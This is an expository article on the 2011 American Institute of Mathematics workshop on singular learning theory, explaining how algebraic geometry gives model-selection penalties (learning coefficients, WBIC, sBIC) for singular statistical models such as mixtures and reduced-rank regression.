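# The December 2011 American Institute of Mathematics workshop on singular learning theory

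## The workshop and the statistical problem behind it

The workshop "Singular learning theory: connecting algebraic geometry and model selection in statistics" ran from 12 to 16 December 2011 at the American Institute of Mathematics (AIM), a Californian institute that hosts week-long research meetings. Russell Steele of McGill University, Bernd Sturmfels of the University of California, Berkeley, and Sumio Watanabe of the Tokyo Institute of Technology organized it. AIM and the US National Science Foundation sponsored it. Watanabe had developed singular learning theory over the preceding decade. It uses algebraic geometry, the study of the solution sets of polynomial equations, to compare statistical models, such as mixture models, hidden Markov models and neural networks, that violate the assumptions behind the standard methods. AI alignment researchers later used the theory to study how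 neural networks learn.

The American Institute of Mathematics announced that the workshop would be in Palo Alto, but its later archive page, *Singular learning theory*, gives the location as San Jose. The page probably shows a newer address, because Grantome, a database of research grants, lists the institute in San Jose for an award that began in August 2012.

### Marginal likelihood and BIC

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions indexed by parameters. The bell-shaped normal distribution with a known spread and an unknown mean is a model with one parameter. A mixture of two such normals has three parameters, the two means and the share of the population in the first group. A researcher who wonders whether a hundred measurements come from one group or two is choosing between these models. Comparing their best fits cannot settle the choice, because the mixture contains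 the single normal as a special case and so always fits at least as well.

The Bayesian way out is to average the fit instead of maximizing it. Each model gets a prior, a probability distribution over its parameters that expresses what the researcher believes before seeing the data. Write w for the parameters, φ(w) for the prior and p(X | w) for the probability (or density) of an observation X when the parameters are w. The marginal likelihood of the model on n observations is

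Z = ∫ p(X₁ | w) p(X₂ | w) ⋯ p(Xₙ | w) φ(w) dw,

which is the probability the model gives to the data after averaging over its parameters. Minus its logarithm, −log Z, is the free energy, a name from statistical physics; some authors call it stochastic complexity. Lower is better. If two models start out equally probable, a difference of 1 in free energy makes the lower one about 2.7 times as probable as the other once the data are in.

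Averaging has a penalty for complexity built into it. A flexible model spreads its prior over many parameter values, and once data accumulate most of those values fit badly. Only a small region around the best fit contributes much to the integral, so the penalty depends on how fast that region shrinks as n grows. In a well-behaved model the data pin down each parameter to within a distance of order 1/√n. With d parameters the volume of the region falls like n^(−d/2), and minus the logarithm of that is (d/2) log n. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*, go through the steps. Near the best fit the log-likelihood is close to a quadratic function and a smooth prior is close to constant, so the integral becomes a Gaussian one, whose value is known. Schwarz turned the result into a criterion in 1978, the Bayesian information criterion:

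BIC = −log(likelihood at the best fit) + (d/2) log n.

It differs from the free energy only by an amount that stays bounded as n grows. It is appealing because it can be computed from a maximum and a parameter count, without an integral.

### Where the parameter count fails

All of this assumes that the model is regular. Lin (2011), in *What is Singular Learning Theory?*, gives two conditions for regularity: different parameter values must give different distributions, and the Fisher information matrix must be positive definite (for this matrix, the same as invertible) everywhere. A model that fails either condition is singular. The Fisher information matrix measures how sharply the distribution changes as the parameters move slightly from a given point. Where it is not invertible, the parameters can move in some direction with no change at second order, and the quadratic in the derivation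 of BIC is flat along that direction.

The mixture of two normals is singular, and it is easy to see where. Suppose the data really come from a single normal with mean 0. The mixture can reproduce that distribution in several ways:

- Both means are 0, and the mixing share can take any value.
- The first group has the whole population and mean 0. The second mean is then free, since no observation comes from that group.
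- The second group has the whole population and mean 0, which frees the first mean.

These solutions form three connected lines in the three-dimensional parameter space, but the derivation of BIC requires an isolated point. No amount of data can distinguish the points on those lines, so the region of good fit shrinks more slowly than n^(−3/2), and the true penalty is smaller than BIC's.

Drton and Plummer measured how much smaller. They gave the mixing share a uniform prior and each mean a normal prior with variance 16. They then simulated 200 data sets at each sample size from 50 to 100, in steps of 10, and estimated the marginal likelihood of each data set by averaging the likelihood over ten million draws from the prior. To make the data sets comparable, they divided each estimate by the likelihood under the true distribution. They plotted the average of twice the logarithm of this ratio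 against log n. If BIC's penalty is correct, the points should fall on a line with slope −3, or −1 for each parameter.

With data from a real mixture, 40% of it centred on −2 and the rest on 2, the slope was −2.98. (Even here two parameter values give the same distribution, because the group labels can be swapped. But those values are isolated points, each contributing its own Gaussian integral, and doubling an integral adds only a constant to its logarithm.) Drton and Plummer then kept the model but changed the data to a single standard normal, and the slope was −1.62. Watanabe's theory, with a value computed by Miki Aoyagi, gives −1.5, and the line with that slope lay inside the simulation's 90% confidence bands. The −1.62 figure is rough, because the sample sizes span only a factor of two, but it is still far from −3.

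In units of free energy, the correct penalty for the mixture on such data is (3/4) log n, half the BIC penalty. This affects the comparison with the single normal, which has one parameter and a penalty of (1/2) log n. Under BIC, the mixture's penalty exceeds the normal's by log n, which at n = 100 is a factor of 100 against the mixture. The correct difference is (1/4) log n, a factor of about 3. Bounded terms will shift both figures, but the gap between them widens as n grows, and BIC's error always favours the simpler model.

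Singular points are too important in model selection to ignore. If a smaller model is in fact sufficient, the data put the larger model at its singular points. The same holds when choosing the number of factors in factor analysis or the number of states in a hidden Markov model.

Drton and Plummer call BIC a state-of-the-art method for many of these problems, and statisticians have proved that it is consistent in many singular settings, meaning that with enough data it picks the smallest true model. But a wide range of other penalties would also be consistent, and in these problems BIC loses its connection to the marginal likelihood, which was the reason for choosing its particular penalty. A corrected parameter count would not restore that connection, because the right penalty for the same mixture model is (3/2) log n if the population has two groups and (3/4) log n if it has one, and the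 number of groups is what the researcher is trying to find out.

Watanabe calls the number in front of log n the learning coefficient. He finds it using resolution of singularities, a change of coordinates that turns a complicated function into a product of powers near each point. The simulation came after the workshop, but Watanabe already knew of the discrepancy. He had shown in 2000, in *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities*, that the free energy of layered neural networks and Gaussian mixtures lies far below BIC. In 2011, the workshop's organizers wrote that this body of work had "not yet been integrated or even well-cited by the larger statistical community".

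### Geometers and statisticians before 2011

Sturmfels came to the problem from algebraic statistics. In many models each probability is a polynomial in the parameters, so the distributions in the model form a geometric shape, and studying that shape with algebra can lead to conclusions about inference. *Geometry of Higher-Order Markov Chains* (Sturmfels, 2012), which AIM lists among the papers arising from the workshop, gives a small example using sequences of symbols. The model generates the last symbol of a sequence by picking an earlier position at random, with fixed weights, and drawing the new symbol from probabilities that depend only on the symbol at that position. With two symbols and two earlier positions, the model has three parameters and there are eight possible sequences.

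Sturmfels proved that the distributions in this small model fill two tetrahedra that share an edge inside a regular octahedron. Because of this shape, with probability one the likelihood has two local maxima, one for each tetrahedron, and the usual fitting procedure (the expectation-maximization algorithm) ends at one or the other depending on where it starts. On the shared edge, both symbols lead to the same probabilities for what follows, so the choice of earlier position makes no difference and the weights could be anything. The normal mixture has the same degeneracy, although the two models look quite different.

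The two communities already had some contact by 2011. AIM had taken up computational algebraic statistics years earlier, and Sullivant (2004) compiled the open problems in *Computational Algebraic Statistics*. On 17 December 2008, Watanabe presented singular estimation to the algebraists in the lecture *Algebraic Geometrical Method in Singular Statistical Estimation*, at a four-day algebraic statistics workshop in Berkeley. Contact from the algebraic side came through Shaowei Lin, a postdoctoral fellow at Berkeley who had written a doctorate under Sturmfels. On 23 September 2011, Lin gave an introduction to the theory at McGill, Steele's university. In the abstract, Lin (2011) described Watanabe's key insight as using resolution of singularities to put a model into a normal form, so that central limit theorems apply to it again. Piotr Zwiernik, another of the workshop's lecturers, had already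 thanked Lin in *An asymptotic approximation of the marginal likelihood for general Markov models* (2010) for an introduction to the algebraic side of the subject. These were personal links among a handful of people, and the workshop was an attempt to widen them.

### Goals and open questions

The organizers had three goals. The first was to introduce statisticians and computer scientists who work on model selection to singular learning theory, especially the use of resolution of singularities. The second was to list open problems in algebraic geometry that arise from complex statistical models that existing results did not cover. The third was for the participants to work together on writing core materials that both geometers and statisticians could read.

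AIM's format suited the second goal in particular. The institute invited participants to suggest open problems before the meeting, to be posted on the workshop website. Some were to be specific enough for progress within the week, others ambitious enough to influence the field afterwards. The lectures were to supply background to those problems, and the schedule left time for discussion and parallel working sessions. The index of *AIM workshop problem lists* includes a list for singular learning theory. The institute also tried to bring in people whom the organizers did not know. Its *2011 Annual Report on the Second ARCC Grant*, which covers its workshops of 2009 and 2010, describes an open application process for a quarter of workshop places.

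The announcement listed four main open problems. Two concerned WAIC, Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion, which estimates how well a model will predict new data and remains valid when the model is singular. The organizers asked how WAIC relates to the criteria that statisticians already used, which was the practical question for statisticians. They named BIC, Akaike's information criterion (AIC, an older estimate of prediction error that relies on regularity) and the deviance information criterion (DIC, a Bayesian relative of AIC), along with tools for particular models such as the scan statistic, which spatial statisticians use to look for clusters.

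They also asked how WAIC behaves in finite samples, especially when a researcher can build real prior knowledge into the analysis. The theory describes what happens as the sample size n goes to infinity. The prior's influence on the leading terms usually fades in that limit, but the prior can matter a good deal at n = 50.

The organizers also asked which fundamental problems in algebraic geometry stand in the way of extending the criteria to generalized estimating equations, which estimate parameters without assuming a parametric form for the likelihood of the data. This was perhaps the most speculative question on the list, because the marginal likelihood and the learning coefficient are both defined from a likelihood, and generalized estimating equations don't specify one.

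The remaining question was how to extend the criteria to data with missing values or measurement error. Both problems are common in applied work, and both add unobserved quantities to the model. Drton and Plummer point out that all the classical models with hidden variables are singular.

### The lectures

Ten people lectured, two each day. *AIM 2011 Singular Learning Theory slides*, a page on Andrew Critch's website, gives their names and lecture titles. Critch was then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, and his *Curriculum Vitae* (2013) lists singular learning theory among his interests.

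| Day | Lecturer | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Mathias Drton | Reduced-rank regression |
| Monday | Shaowei Lin | Singular learning theory from the side of algebraic geometry |
| Tuesday | Anton Leykin | Computing learning coefficients by symbolic and numerical methods |
| Tuesday | Sumio Watanabe | Algebraic geometry and model selection |
| Wednesday | Franz Kiraly | Approximate algebra for estimating parameters |
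| Wednesday | Helene Massam | Bayes factors and the geometry of loglinear models for discrete data |
| Thursday | Martyn Plummer | Bayesian model selection |
| Thursday | Miki Aoyagi | Singularities in learning theory and real log canonical thresholds |
| Friday | Piotr Zwiernik | Large-sample behaviour of the marginal likelihood for general Markov models |
| Friday | Alexander Schliep | Model selection in bioinformatics |

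Monday opened with the example of reduced-rank regression, which predicts several outcomes from several inputs while limiting the rank of the coefficient matrix, so that the predictions depend on only a few combinations of the inputs. Choosing the rank raises the same difficulty as choosing the number of groups in a mixture. Lin then presented the general mathematics, from the marginal likelihood to the algebra that yields the learning coefficient.

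Several other lectures were about computing the learning coefficient for specific models. Leykin's included a short demonstration in Macaulay2, a program for computations in algebraic geometry. Aoyagi spoke on the real log canonical threshold, the algebraic quantity from which the learning coefficient comes. Aoyagi's calculations had produced the value behind the slope of −1.5 for the normal mixture. Zwiernik covered general Markov models, which describe variables linked in a tree, some of them hidden. Among the statisticians, Massam spoke on Bayes factors, which are ratios of marginal likelihoods, and Plummer on Bayesian model selection in general. Schliep's lecture was billed as "three short stories" from bioinformatics.

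AIM's archive page also has entries for a participant list, a schedule and a report on the workshop's activities. The account of the programme above is based on the announcement and the lecture slides, neither of which covers what the working groups did.

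## How algebraic geometry measures a singular model's complexity

Shaowei Lin's lecture on the opening day went step by step from the marginal likelihood to the learning coefficient. Lin's slides for the American Institute of Mathematics, dated 12 December 2011, begin with an integral to approximate for a large sample size n:

Z(n) = ∫∫ (1 − x²y²)^(n/2) dx dy, where x and y both run from 0 to 1.

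It comes from a model of coin tossing. Someone has a fair coin and a second coin that may favour heads. The second coin lands heads with probability (1 + x)/2. They toss it with probability y and the fair coin otherwise, so the overall probability of heads is (1 + xy)/2. Suppose the results are in fact those of a fair coin.

The Kullback-Leibler function K(w) measures how far a model is from the truth at each parameter value w. It is the average of log(q(X)/p(X | w)) over observations X from the true distribution q, so it is zero where the model reproduces the truth and positive everywhere else. For the coins, K(x, y) = −½ log(1 − x²y²), and the integral above is a special case of

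Z(n) = ∫ e^(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw,

with a uniform prior φ. Apart from random fluctuations in the data, Z(n) is the marginal likelihood divided by the likelihood under the true distribution. The penalty for complexity is −log Z(n).

### Why the Laplace approximation fails

BIC's derivation uses Laplace's approximation. If K has a single minimum at w₀, and H is its Hessian there (the matrix of second derivatives), then

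Z(n) ≈ φ(w₀) √((2π)^d / det H) · n^(−d/2).

BIC's penalty comes from the last factor. In the coin model, K is close to x²y²/2 near the origin. All its second derivatives are zero at the origin, so the determinant is zero and the formula divides by zero. The determinant is also zero at the other minima, which fill the edge x = 0, where the second coin is fair too, and the edge y = 0, where the second coin is never tossed.

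This particular integral is simple enough to do directly. K depends only on the product s = xy, and if x and y are uniform then s has density −log s. Only values of s up to about 1/√n contribute much, and there −log s is roughly ½ log n. A Gaussian integral remains, and the result is

Z(n) ≈ √(π/8) · n^(−1/2) log n,

which agrees with the leading term in Lin's slides. Leaving out constants, the penalty at n = 10,000 is 2.4, while BIC's for two parameters is 9.2. It is even below the 4.6 for a single coin of unknown bias, which has only one parameter. The reason is the density −log s, which grows without limit as s approaches 0. A uniform prior on x and y is far from uniform on the probability of heads, and it favours coins that are almost fair.

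### From monomials to the general case

Most models do not reduce to one product, so Lin turned to a theorem of Arnol'd, Gusein-Zade and Varchenko about monomials, which are products of powers of the variables. Over a small box with a corner at the origin,

∫ e^(−n w₁^κ₁ ⋯ w_d^κ_d) w₁^τ₁ ⋯ w_d^τ_d dw ≈ C n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1),

where λ is the smallest of the ratios (τᵢ + 1)/κᵢ and m, the multiplicity, is the number of variables that attain it (Lin's slides write θ for m). The powers τ allow for a prior that vanishes somewhere, or for a change of coordinates. For the coins, K is x²y² times a factor that is never zero, and such a factor affects only C. Both ratios are 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2, as the direct calculation found.

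In a November 2011 talk, Lin derived the rule from the zeta function ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^(−z) φ(w) dw. When K and φ are monomials, the integral splits into one-dimensional pieces, and each contributes a factor 1/(τᵢ + 1 − κᵢz). The function therefore has a pole, where it blows up, at each ratio (τᵢ + 1)/κᵢ. Multiplying Z(n) by n^(z−1) and integrating over n gives ζ(z) times the gamma function. If Z(n) falls like n^(−λ), that integral converges until z reaches λ, so λ is the smallest pole. Ties between the ratios raise the order of the pole, and each extra order adds a factor of log n. Geometers call the pair (λ, m) the real log canonical threshold (RLCT) of K.

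Lin (2012), in *Understanding the Curse of Singularities in Machine Learning*, gives a one-parameter example. The observations are pairs of normal variables with means ω² and ω³ and variance 1. Each ω gives a different distribution, but the Fisher information vanishes at ω = 0 because both means have zero derivative there. If the true ω is 0, K behaves like ω⁴/2 near that point, and the rule gives λ = 1/4. For any other true ω, the penalty is the regular (1/2) log n.

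To handle functions that are not monomials, Watanabe used resolution of singularities, which Heisuke Hironaka proved possible in 1964. For any analytic function f (one that equals its power series near each point), there is a change of coordinates w = ρ(μ), defined on finitely many patches, that turns f on each patch into a monomial in μ times a factor that is never zero. The Jacobian determinant, which measures how ρ stretches volume, also takes this form, and the exponents of its monomial give the τᵢ in the rule.

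A regular model shows how a resolution works. After a linear change of variables, its K looks like w₁² + ⋯ + w_d², a sum rather than a monomial. The substitution w₁ = u and wᵢ = uvᵢ for i ≥ 2, called a blow-up, turns this sum into u²(1 + v₂² + ⋯ + v_d²) and has Jacobian determinant u^(d−1). The only ratio is ((d − 1) + 1)/2 = d/2, attained once, and the other patches give the same result by symmetry. So λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives BIC's penalty.

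In general, one applies the rule on every patch and takes the smallest λ, then the largest m among the patches with that λ. The resolution must also handle the prior and the inequalities that bound the parameter space. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, stresses the boundary because the parameters of a simple model often lie on the boundary of a more complex model's parameter space, as when a mixing share is 0.

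### Watanabe's expansion of the free energy

So far K has been an average over the true distribution. Real data give a sample average Kₙ(w), which fluctuates around K(w). Watanabe proved that in the resolved coordinates it takes the form

Kₙ = μ^(2κ) − μ^κ ξₙ(μ)/√n,

where μ^κ is short for a monomial and ξₙ converges to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values are jointly normal. Multiplied by n, the right-hand side becomes (√n μ^κ)² − (√n μ^κ) ξₙ. The noise thus acts on the same scale as the signal, and it changes the marginal likelihood by a random factor that does not grow with n. The free energy is therefore

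−log Zₙ = nSₙ + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + Rₙ.

Here Zₙ is the marginal likelihood, Sₙ is the average of −log q(Xᵢ) over the data, λ is the learning coefficient, and Rₙ is a random term whose distribution converges as n grows. Approximations based on this formula leave out Rₙ. Because Rₙ doesn't shrink, their estimates of the free energy can be off by a few units however large the sample is.

### Fiber ideals and Newton polyhedra

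Hironaka's theorem guarantees that a resolution exists, but Lin calls finding one "the most difficult computation in singular learning". The logarithm in K adds to the difficulty, because the known algorithms become intractable on functions that are not polynomials. In many models, however, the probabilities themselves are polynomials in the parameters, and Lin found a way to use this.

Suppose a model has finitely many outcomes, with probabilities pᵢ(w) and true probabilities qᵢ. Near the truth, K lies between two constant multiples of the sum of squares Σ(pᵢ(w) − qᵢ)². Replacing K with that sum amounts to rescaling n by a constant, which does not change λ or m. This removes the logarithm, so one can work with the polynomials pᵢ(w) − qᵢ.

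These polynomials and all their combinations with polynomial coefficients form the fiber ideal. The fiber is the set of parameter values where the polynomials all vanish, which are the values that reproduce the truth. Any set of polynomials that generates the same ideal gives the same threshold, so one can pick the simplest. Lin proved that the smallest threshold of the ideal over all points of the fiber is the pair (2λ, m). The factor of 2 appears because the ideal contains the differences and K behaves like their squares.

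The threshold can often be found from the ideal's Newton polyhedron. Each monomial that appears in the ideal gives a point whose coordinates are its exponents, and the polyhedron is the convex hull of these points. The distance l is the value of t at which the diagonal (t, t, …, t), starting from the origin, enters the polyhedron, and the threshold is 1/l. The multiplicity is the codimension of the face where the diagonal enters, so in the plane it is 1 on an edge and 2 at a corner.

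For the coins, the two differences are xy/2 and −xy/2, so xy generates the ideal. The Newton polyhedron consists of all points with both coordinates at least 1, and the diagonal enters it at its corner (1, 1). The distance is 1 and the multiplicity is 2, so 2λ = 1 and Z(n) is again about C n^(−1/2) log n. In a regular model with d parameters, the parameters generate the ideal. The diagonal enters the polyhedron where its coordinates add up to 1, at t = 1/d, which again makes λ = d/2.

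A more complex example in the slides is the ideal generated by x⁴, x²y, xy³ and y⁴. The diagonal crosses the edge between (0, 4) and (2, 1) at t = 8/5, so the threshold is 5/8 with multiplicity 1. In an April 2012 version of the talk, Lin adds a prior proportional to x, which replaces the diagonal with the ray (2t, t). This ray enters at the corner (2, 1), and the threshold rises to 1 with multiplicity 2, because a prior that vanishes at the true parameters makes the penalty larger.

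The picture is exact if monomials generate the ideal. Otherwise, 1/l is only an upper bound that depends on the choice of coordinates. The normal mixture from the simulation, which is not in Lin's slides, shows this. Let a be the mixing share, μ₁ and μ₂ the means, and suppose the data come from a single standard normal. The mixture matches that distribution when aμ₁ + (1 − a)μ₂ and aμ₁² + (1 − a)μ₂² are both zero, and these two polynomials generate the ideal. Near a point with both means 0 and a strictly between 0 and 1, the first polynomial contains the terms μ₁ and μ₂. The diagonal therefore enters at t = 1/2, so the bound on λ is 1.

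The coordinate u = aμ₁ + (1 − a)μ₂ can replace μ₁. When u = 0, the second polynomial is a multiple of μ₂², so u and μ₂² generate the ideal. The diagonal meets the edge from (1, 0) to (0, 2) at t = 2/3, so the threshold is 3/2 and λ is 3/4. Points where one group is empty and its mean is not 0 give the larger value λ = 1, so they do not change the result. The value λ = 3/4 gives the (3/4) log n that the simulation was compared with.

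### The 132 patients

Lin's main statistical example was a table of 132 patients with schizophrenia. Its rows show how often relatives visited (regularly, rarely or never), and its columns divide the patients by number of years. Lin's slides call these years recovery time, while *Marginal Likelihood Integrals for Mixtures of Independence Models* (Lin, Sturmfels and Xu, 2008) calls them length of hospital stay. The model has two hidden groups of patients, and within each group visits and years are independent. It has nine parameters, one for the groups' relative sizes and four for each group.

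Lin and colleagues had computed the marginal likelihood exactly by multiplying out the likelihood into monomials, integrating each one as a ratio of factorials, and adding up the results. For the patient data, the result is a fraction whose numerator has 143 digits. The method suits small samples because the number of terms grows quickly with sample size. A four-by-four table with only 40 observations requires 3,892,097 terms.

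For the asymptotic formula, Lin took the model's best-fitting table as the true distribution. In this model the coefficient depends mainly on the rank of the true table:

- At rank 2, the model's tables form a seven-dimensional set, so two of the nine parameters are redundant. The coefficient is 7/2.
- At rank 1, visits and years are independent and one group would be enough. The coefficient is 5/2. It comes from parameter values at which one group is empty, where the ideal has threshold 5. If the two groups are identical, the threshold is at least 6. In the normal mixture it was the other way round, and the coinciding groups set the coefficient.
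- Lin (2012), in *Studying Model Asymptotics with Singular Learning Theory*, also lists rank-2 tables with zeros in certain cells, where the coefficient is 4 or 9/2. Only the last of these agrees with BIC.

The best-fitting table has rank 2 and no zeros, so the penalty is (7/2) log n. The results were:

| Method | Penalty | Free energy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact integral | none needed | 273.19 |
| Singular approximation | (7/2) log n | 275.91 |
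| BIC, as tabulated in the slides | stated as (9/2) log n | 278.36 |
| BIC, recalculated | (9/2) log n | 280.80 |

The last row is recalculated because the BIC value in the slides does not match its stated penalty. Raising the coefficient of log n from 7/2 to 9/2 should add log 132, or 4.88, but the slides' values differ by only 2.44. Their figure of 278.36 corresponds to a penalty of 4 log n, perhaps because a three-by-three table of probabilities has eight free entries. A version of the 2010 paper that Lin revised after the workshop gives 280.80.

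The correction strengthens the case against BIC. The singular approximation differs from the exact free energy by 2.7, so it understates the marginal likelihood by a factor of about 15. BIC differs by 7.6, a factor of about 2,000. The singular approximation leaves out the bounded terms, so an error of a few units is expected, but one data set is not enough to determine how large that error usually is.

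### Computing coefficients for other models

Programs for resolving singularities existed, but Lin reports that the statistical problems were too big for them and that no program computed real log canonical thresholds. Lin wrote libraries that handle the Newton polyhedron part of the calculation. The user still has to find coordinates in which monomials generate the ideal, and in the patient example Lin did much of this by hand, case by case. Three other lecturers at the workshop had worked on ways around this difficulty.

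Anton Leykin's approach avoids resolution. In *Algorithms for Bernstein-Sato polynomials and multiplier ideals* (2010), Berkesch and Leykin compute the thresholds of a polynomial f from b(s), the monic polynomial of lowest degree for which some differential operator turns f^(s+1) into b(s) f^s. For f = x², differentiating x^(2s+2) twice gives (2s + 2)(2s + 1)x^(2s), so dividing by 4 gives b(s) = (s + 1)(s + ½). Its largest root is −½, and dropping the minus sign gives the threshold of x². Berkesch and Leykin implemented algorithms in Macaulay2 for single polynomials and for ideals.

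Their thresholds are over the complex numbers, but statistical parameters are real. In *An asymptotic approximation of the marginal likelihood for general Markov models*, Piotr Zwiernik points out that the complex and real thresholds can differ. For x² + y² + z², the complex threshold is 1 and the real one is 3/2, which is the correct coefficient for a regular model with three parameters. The complex threshold is never larger than the real one, so it gives a lower bound on it, and a Newton polyhedron gives an upper bound. Working with the ideal removes the difference in this example, since the ideal generated by x, y and z has threshold 3 over both the real and complex numbers.

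Miki Aoyagi looked for formulas that cover a whole family of models at once. Aoyagi's *Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory* gives bounds for singularities of "Vandermonde matrix type". These involve sums of weights times powers, like aμ₁ᵏ + (1 − a)μ₂ᵏ in the normal mixture, and also occur in neural networks with one hidden layer. Aoyagi's *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) treats deep linear networks and three-layer networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), but still describes the theoretical analysis of singular models as in its early stages. Kurumadani's *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) notes that the coefficients are known for regular models, while exact values are harder to obtain for singular ones.

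In Zwiernik's tree models, which biologists use to reconstruct evolutionary descent, the variables are binary and only the leaves are observed. Zwiernik found that the penalty depends on the data only through which pairs of observed variables have zero covariance. The smallest case has seven parameters, with one hidden variable influencing three observed ones. Its penalty is (7/2) log n if all three observed variables are correlated, (5/2) log n if only two of them are, and 2 log n if none are. BIC's penalty is (7/2) log n in all three cases. For larger trees, the penalty can also include a log log n term.

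These formulas assume that the observed proportions eventually match a distribution in the model exactly, but real proportions only come close. *Marginal likelihood and model selection for Gaussian latent tree and forest models* (2014), which Drton, Lin and Zwiernik wrote with Weihs, derives the thresholds needed to apply Drton and Plummer's generalization of BIC to trees of normally distributed variables.

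## The model selection criteria that followed

The American Institute of Mathematics credits two papers to the workshop. Sturmfels's paper on higher-order Markov chains gives explicit linear and quadratic equations for the model, for any sequence length and number of symbols. The two local maxima in the two-symbol case confirm a conjecture of Donald Richards. The paper is about maximum likelihood, so it has little bearing on the choice between singular models.

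The other paper, Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), does bear on that choice. It introduces WBIC, which estimates the free energy of a singular model from simulated parameter values. Another criterion, the singular BIC (sBIC) of Drton and Plummer, is not on the institute's list. Drton and Plummer write in their acknowledgements that their collaboration started at a workshop at the institute, but they don't name or date it. It was most likely the December 2011 workshop, since both lectured there and a version of their paper was out by 2013.

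### A penalty that depends on the answer

WBIC and sBIC are two ways around the same obstacle. As the normal mixture showed, λ depends on the true distribution, which is what the researcher is trying to find. Reduced-rank regression, the subject of Drton's lecture, shows the difficulty well. The model writes its coefficient matrix, of rank at most i, as the product of two thinner matrices. Aoyagi and Watanabe had worked out its learning coefficients in 2005. For five outcomes and three inputs they are:

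| Model | True rank 0 | True rank 1 | True rank 2 | True rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 0 | 0 | | | |
| Rank at most 1 | 3/2 | 7/2 | | |
| Rank at most 2 | 3 | 9/2 | 6 | |
| Rank at most 3 | 9/2 | 11/2 | 13/2 | 15/2 |

The last number in each row is half the dimension of the set of matrices in the model, the penalty statisticians normally use when they apply BIC here. The others are smaller. A rank-1 matrix, for example, is a column of five numbers times a row of three. If the true matrix is zero, the product is correct whenever the row is zero, whatever the column is. The data then determine only three numbers, and λ is 3/2. If the true rank is 1, the data determine all seven dimensions, and λ is 7/2.

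Suppose that n = 100, that ranks 0 and 1 have equal prior probability, and that the best rank-1 fit has a likelihood a million times that of rank 0. Assuming that either rank is the true one then makes the other come out more probable. If the true rank is 0, the penalty divides the million by 100^(3/2), or 1,000, so rank 1 comes out 1,000 times as probable as rank 0. If the true rank is 1, the penalty divides the million by 100^(7/2), or ten million, so rank 0 comes out ten times as probable as rank 1.

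Estimating the true matrix and looking up its coefficient does not help, because noise makes the best-fitting matrix in the rank-1 model have rank 1 even when the true matrix is zero. The lookup therefore always gives BIC's penalty.

Drton's lecture proposed a two-step method, according to Watanabe, whose paper cites the lecture but dates the workshop to 2010. The researcher first uses BIC to select a provisional model, then compares all the models again using the learning coefficients that would be correct if the provisional model were true. If another model wins, it becomes the provisional one, and the researcher repeats the comparison until the provisional model wins. In the example above this never happens, because BIC selects rank 0, the coefficients for true rank 0 lead to rank 1, and the coefficients for true rank 1 lead back to rank 0.

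### WBIC

Watanabe's way out is to estimate the free energy without knowing λ. Write Lₙ(w) for the average of −log p(Xᵢ | w) over the data, so that nLₙ(w) is minus the log-likelihood. The posterior distribution weights each parameter value by its prior and its likelihood. Raising the likelihood to a power β between 0 and 1, called the inverse temperature, weakens the influence of the data: β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior and β = 0 gives the prior. The criterion is

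WBIC = the posterior average of nLₙ(w) at β = 1/log n.

With 500 observations β is about 0.16, so each observation has roughly a sixth of its usual influence.

To see why this average tracks the free energy, define

F(β) = −log ∫ e^(−nβLₙ(w)) φ(w) dw.

F(0) is 0 because the prior integrates to 1, and F(1) is the free energy. The derivative of F at β is the posterior average of nLₙ(w) at inverse temperature β. By the mean value theorem, this derivative equals F(1) − F(0), the free energy, at some β between 0 and 1. That β is unique because the derivative decreases as β grows. The free energy is therefore exactly the posterior average at this β, which still has to be found.

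Singular learning theory gives the value of β at which the derivative of F(β) equals the free energy, to leading order. Let w₀ be the best parameter value. To leading order, F(β) is nβLₙ(w₀) + λ log(nβ), so its derivative is nLₙ(w₀) + λ/β. The free energy is nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n. The derivative and the free energy therefore agree when 1/β = log n, whatever the value of λ.

WBIC therefore takes less computation than thermodynamic integration, the standard way to compute a free energy from F, which needs simulations at many temperatures instead of one. In a regular model, WBIC agrees with BIC apart from an error that vanishes as n grows. In singular models, it leaves out the log log n term of the free energy, and in some of them it also has a random error that grows like the square root of log n. Watanabe proved that this random error disappears in reduced-rank regression.

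The same formula gives an estimate of λ. Because the average changes with λ/β, one can compute it at two temperatures and divide the difference between the two averages by the difference in 1/β. Estimating λ from samples became important for neural networks. *The Local Learning Coefficient* applies a scalable estimator to models with up to 100 million parameters.

Watanabe tried both calculations on reduced-rank regression with six inputs, six outcomes and a true rank of 3. He generated 100 data sets of 500 observations each and compared ranks 1 to 6. WBIC chose rank 3 every time. For that rank, the estimates of λ averaged 13.44, compared with a theoretical value of 13.5. The estimates were least accurate for rank 6, where they averaged 16.53 compared with a theoretical value of 17. Watanabe attributes this error to the smaller terms in the expansion.

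The choice of rank was easy. On average, rank 2 scored 3,018 worse than rank 3, while BIC's extra penalty for rank 3 is only about 22. BIC also penalizes ranks above 3 more heavily than the theory requires, so it would almost certainly have chosen rank 3 too. The experiment illustrates how to use WBIC, as Watanabe intended, but it is not evidence that WBIC has an advantage over BIC.

### How far WBIC is off

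In *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2016), Friel, McKeone and colleagues tested WBIC on models where they could check its accuracy. They found that it performs adequately with informative priors but can systematically overestimate the marginal likelihood, and so underestimate the free energy, especially in small samples.

Their simplest case shows where the error comes from. The data are 50 draws from a standard normal distribution, and the model is a normal with unknown mean and known variance. The prior for the mean is normal, with variance 10, 100 or 1,000. A wider prior puts less probability near the data, which lowers the marginal likelihood. WBIC hardly changes, because even at their reduced weight the data determine the mean well enough that the prior's width barely matters. Friel and colleagues' formulas imply that WBIC is too low by about 1.2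 when the prior variance is 10 and by about 3.5 when it is 1,000. The larger error overstates the marginal likelihood about thirtyfold. More data would not remove the error, which settles at half the logarithm of the prior variance.

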